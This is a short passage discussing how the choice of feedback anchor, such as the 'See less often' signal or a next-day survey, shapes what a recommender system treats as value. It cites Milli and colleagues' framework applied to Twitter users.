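The choice of anchor still determines what counts as value. People use "See less often" on posts they consciously reject, so this anchor would probably miss the regret of a viewer who scrolls until one in the morning and wishes the next day that they hadn't. Anchoring on a next-day survey might capture that regret and give the same likes and replies different weights. Milli and colleagues accept this, and their framework is partly meant to make designers say what they value before they optimize anything. They applied the method to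 millions of Twitter users but evaluated it qualitatively, by judging how well the model captured the intended meaning of value. It would take a live test to find out whether people prefer a feed ranked this way.
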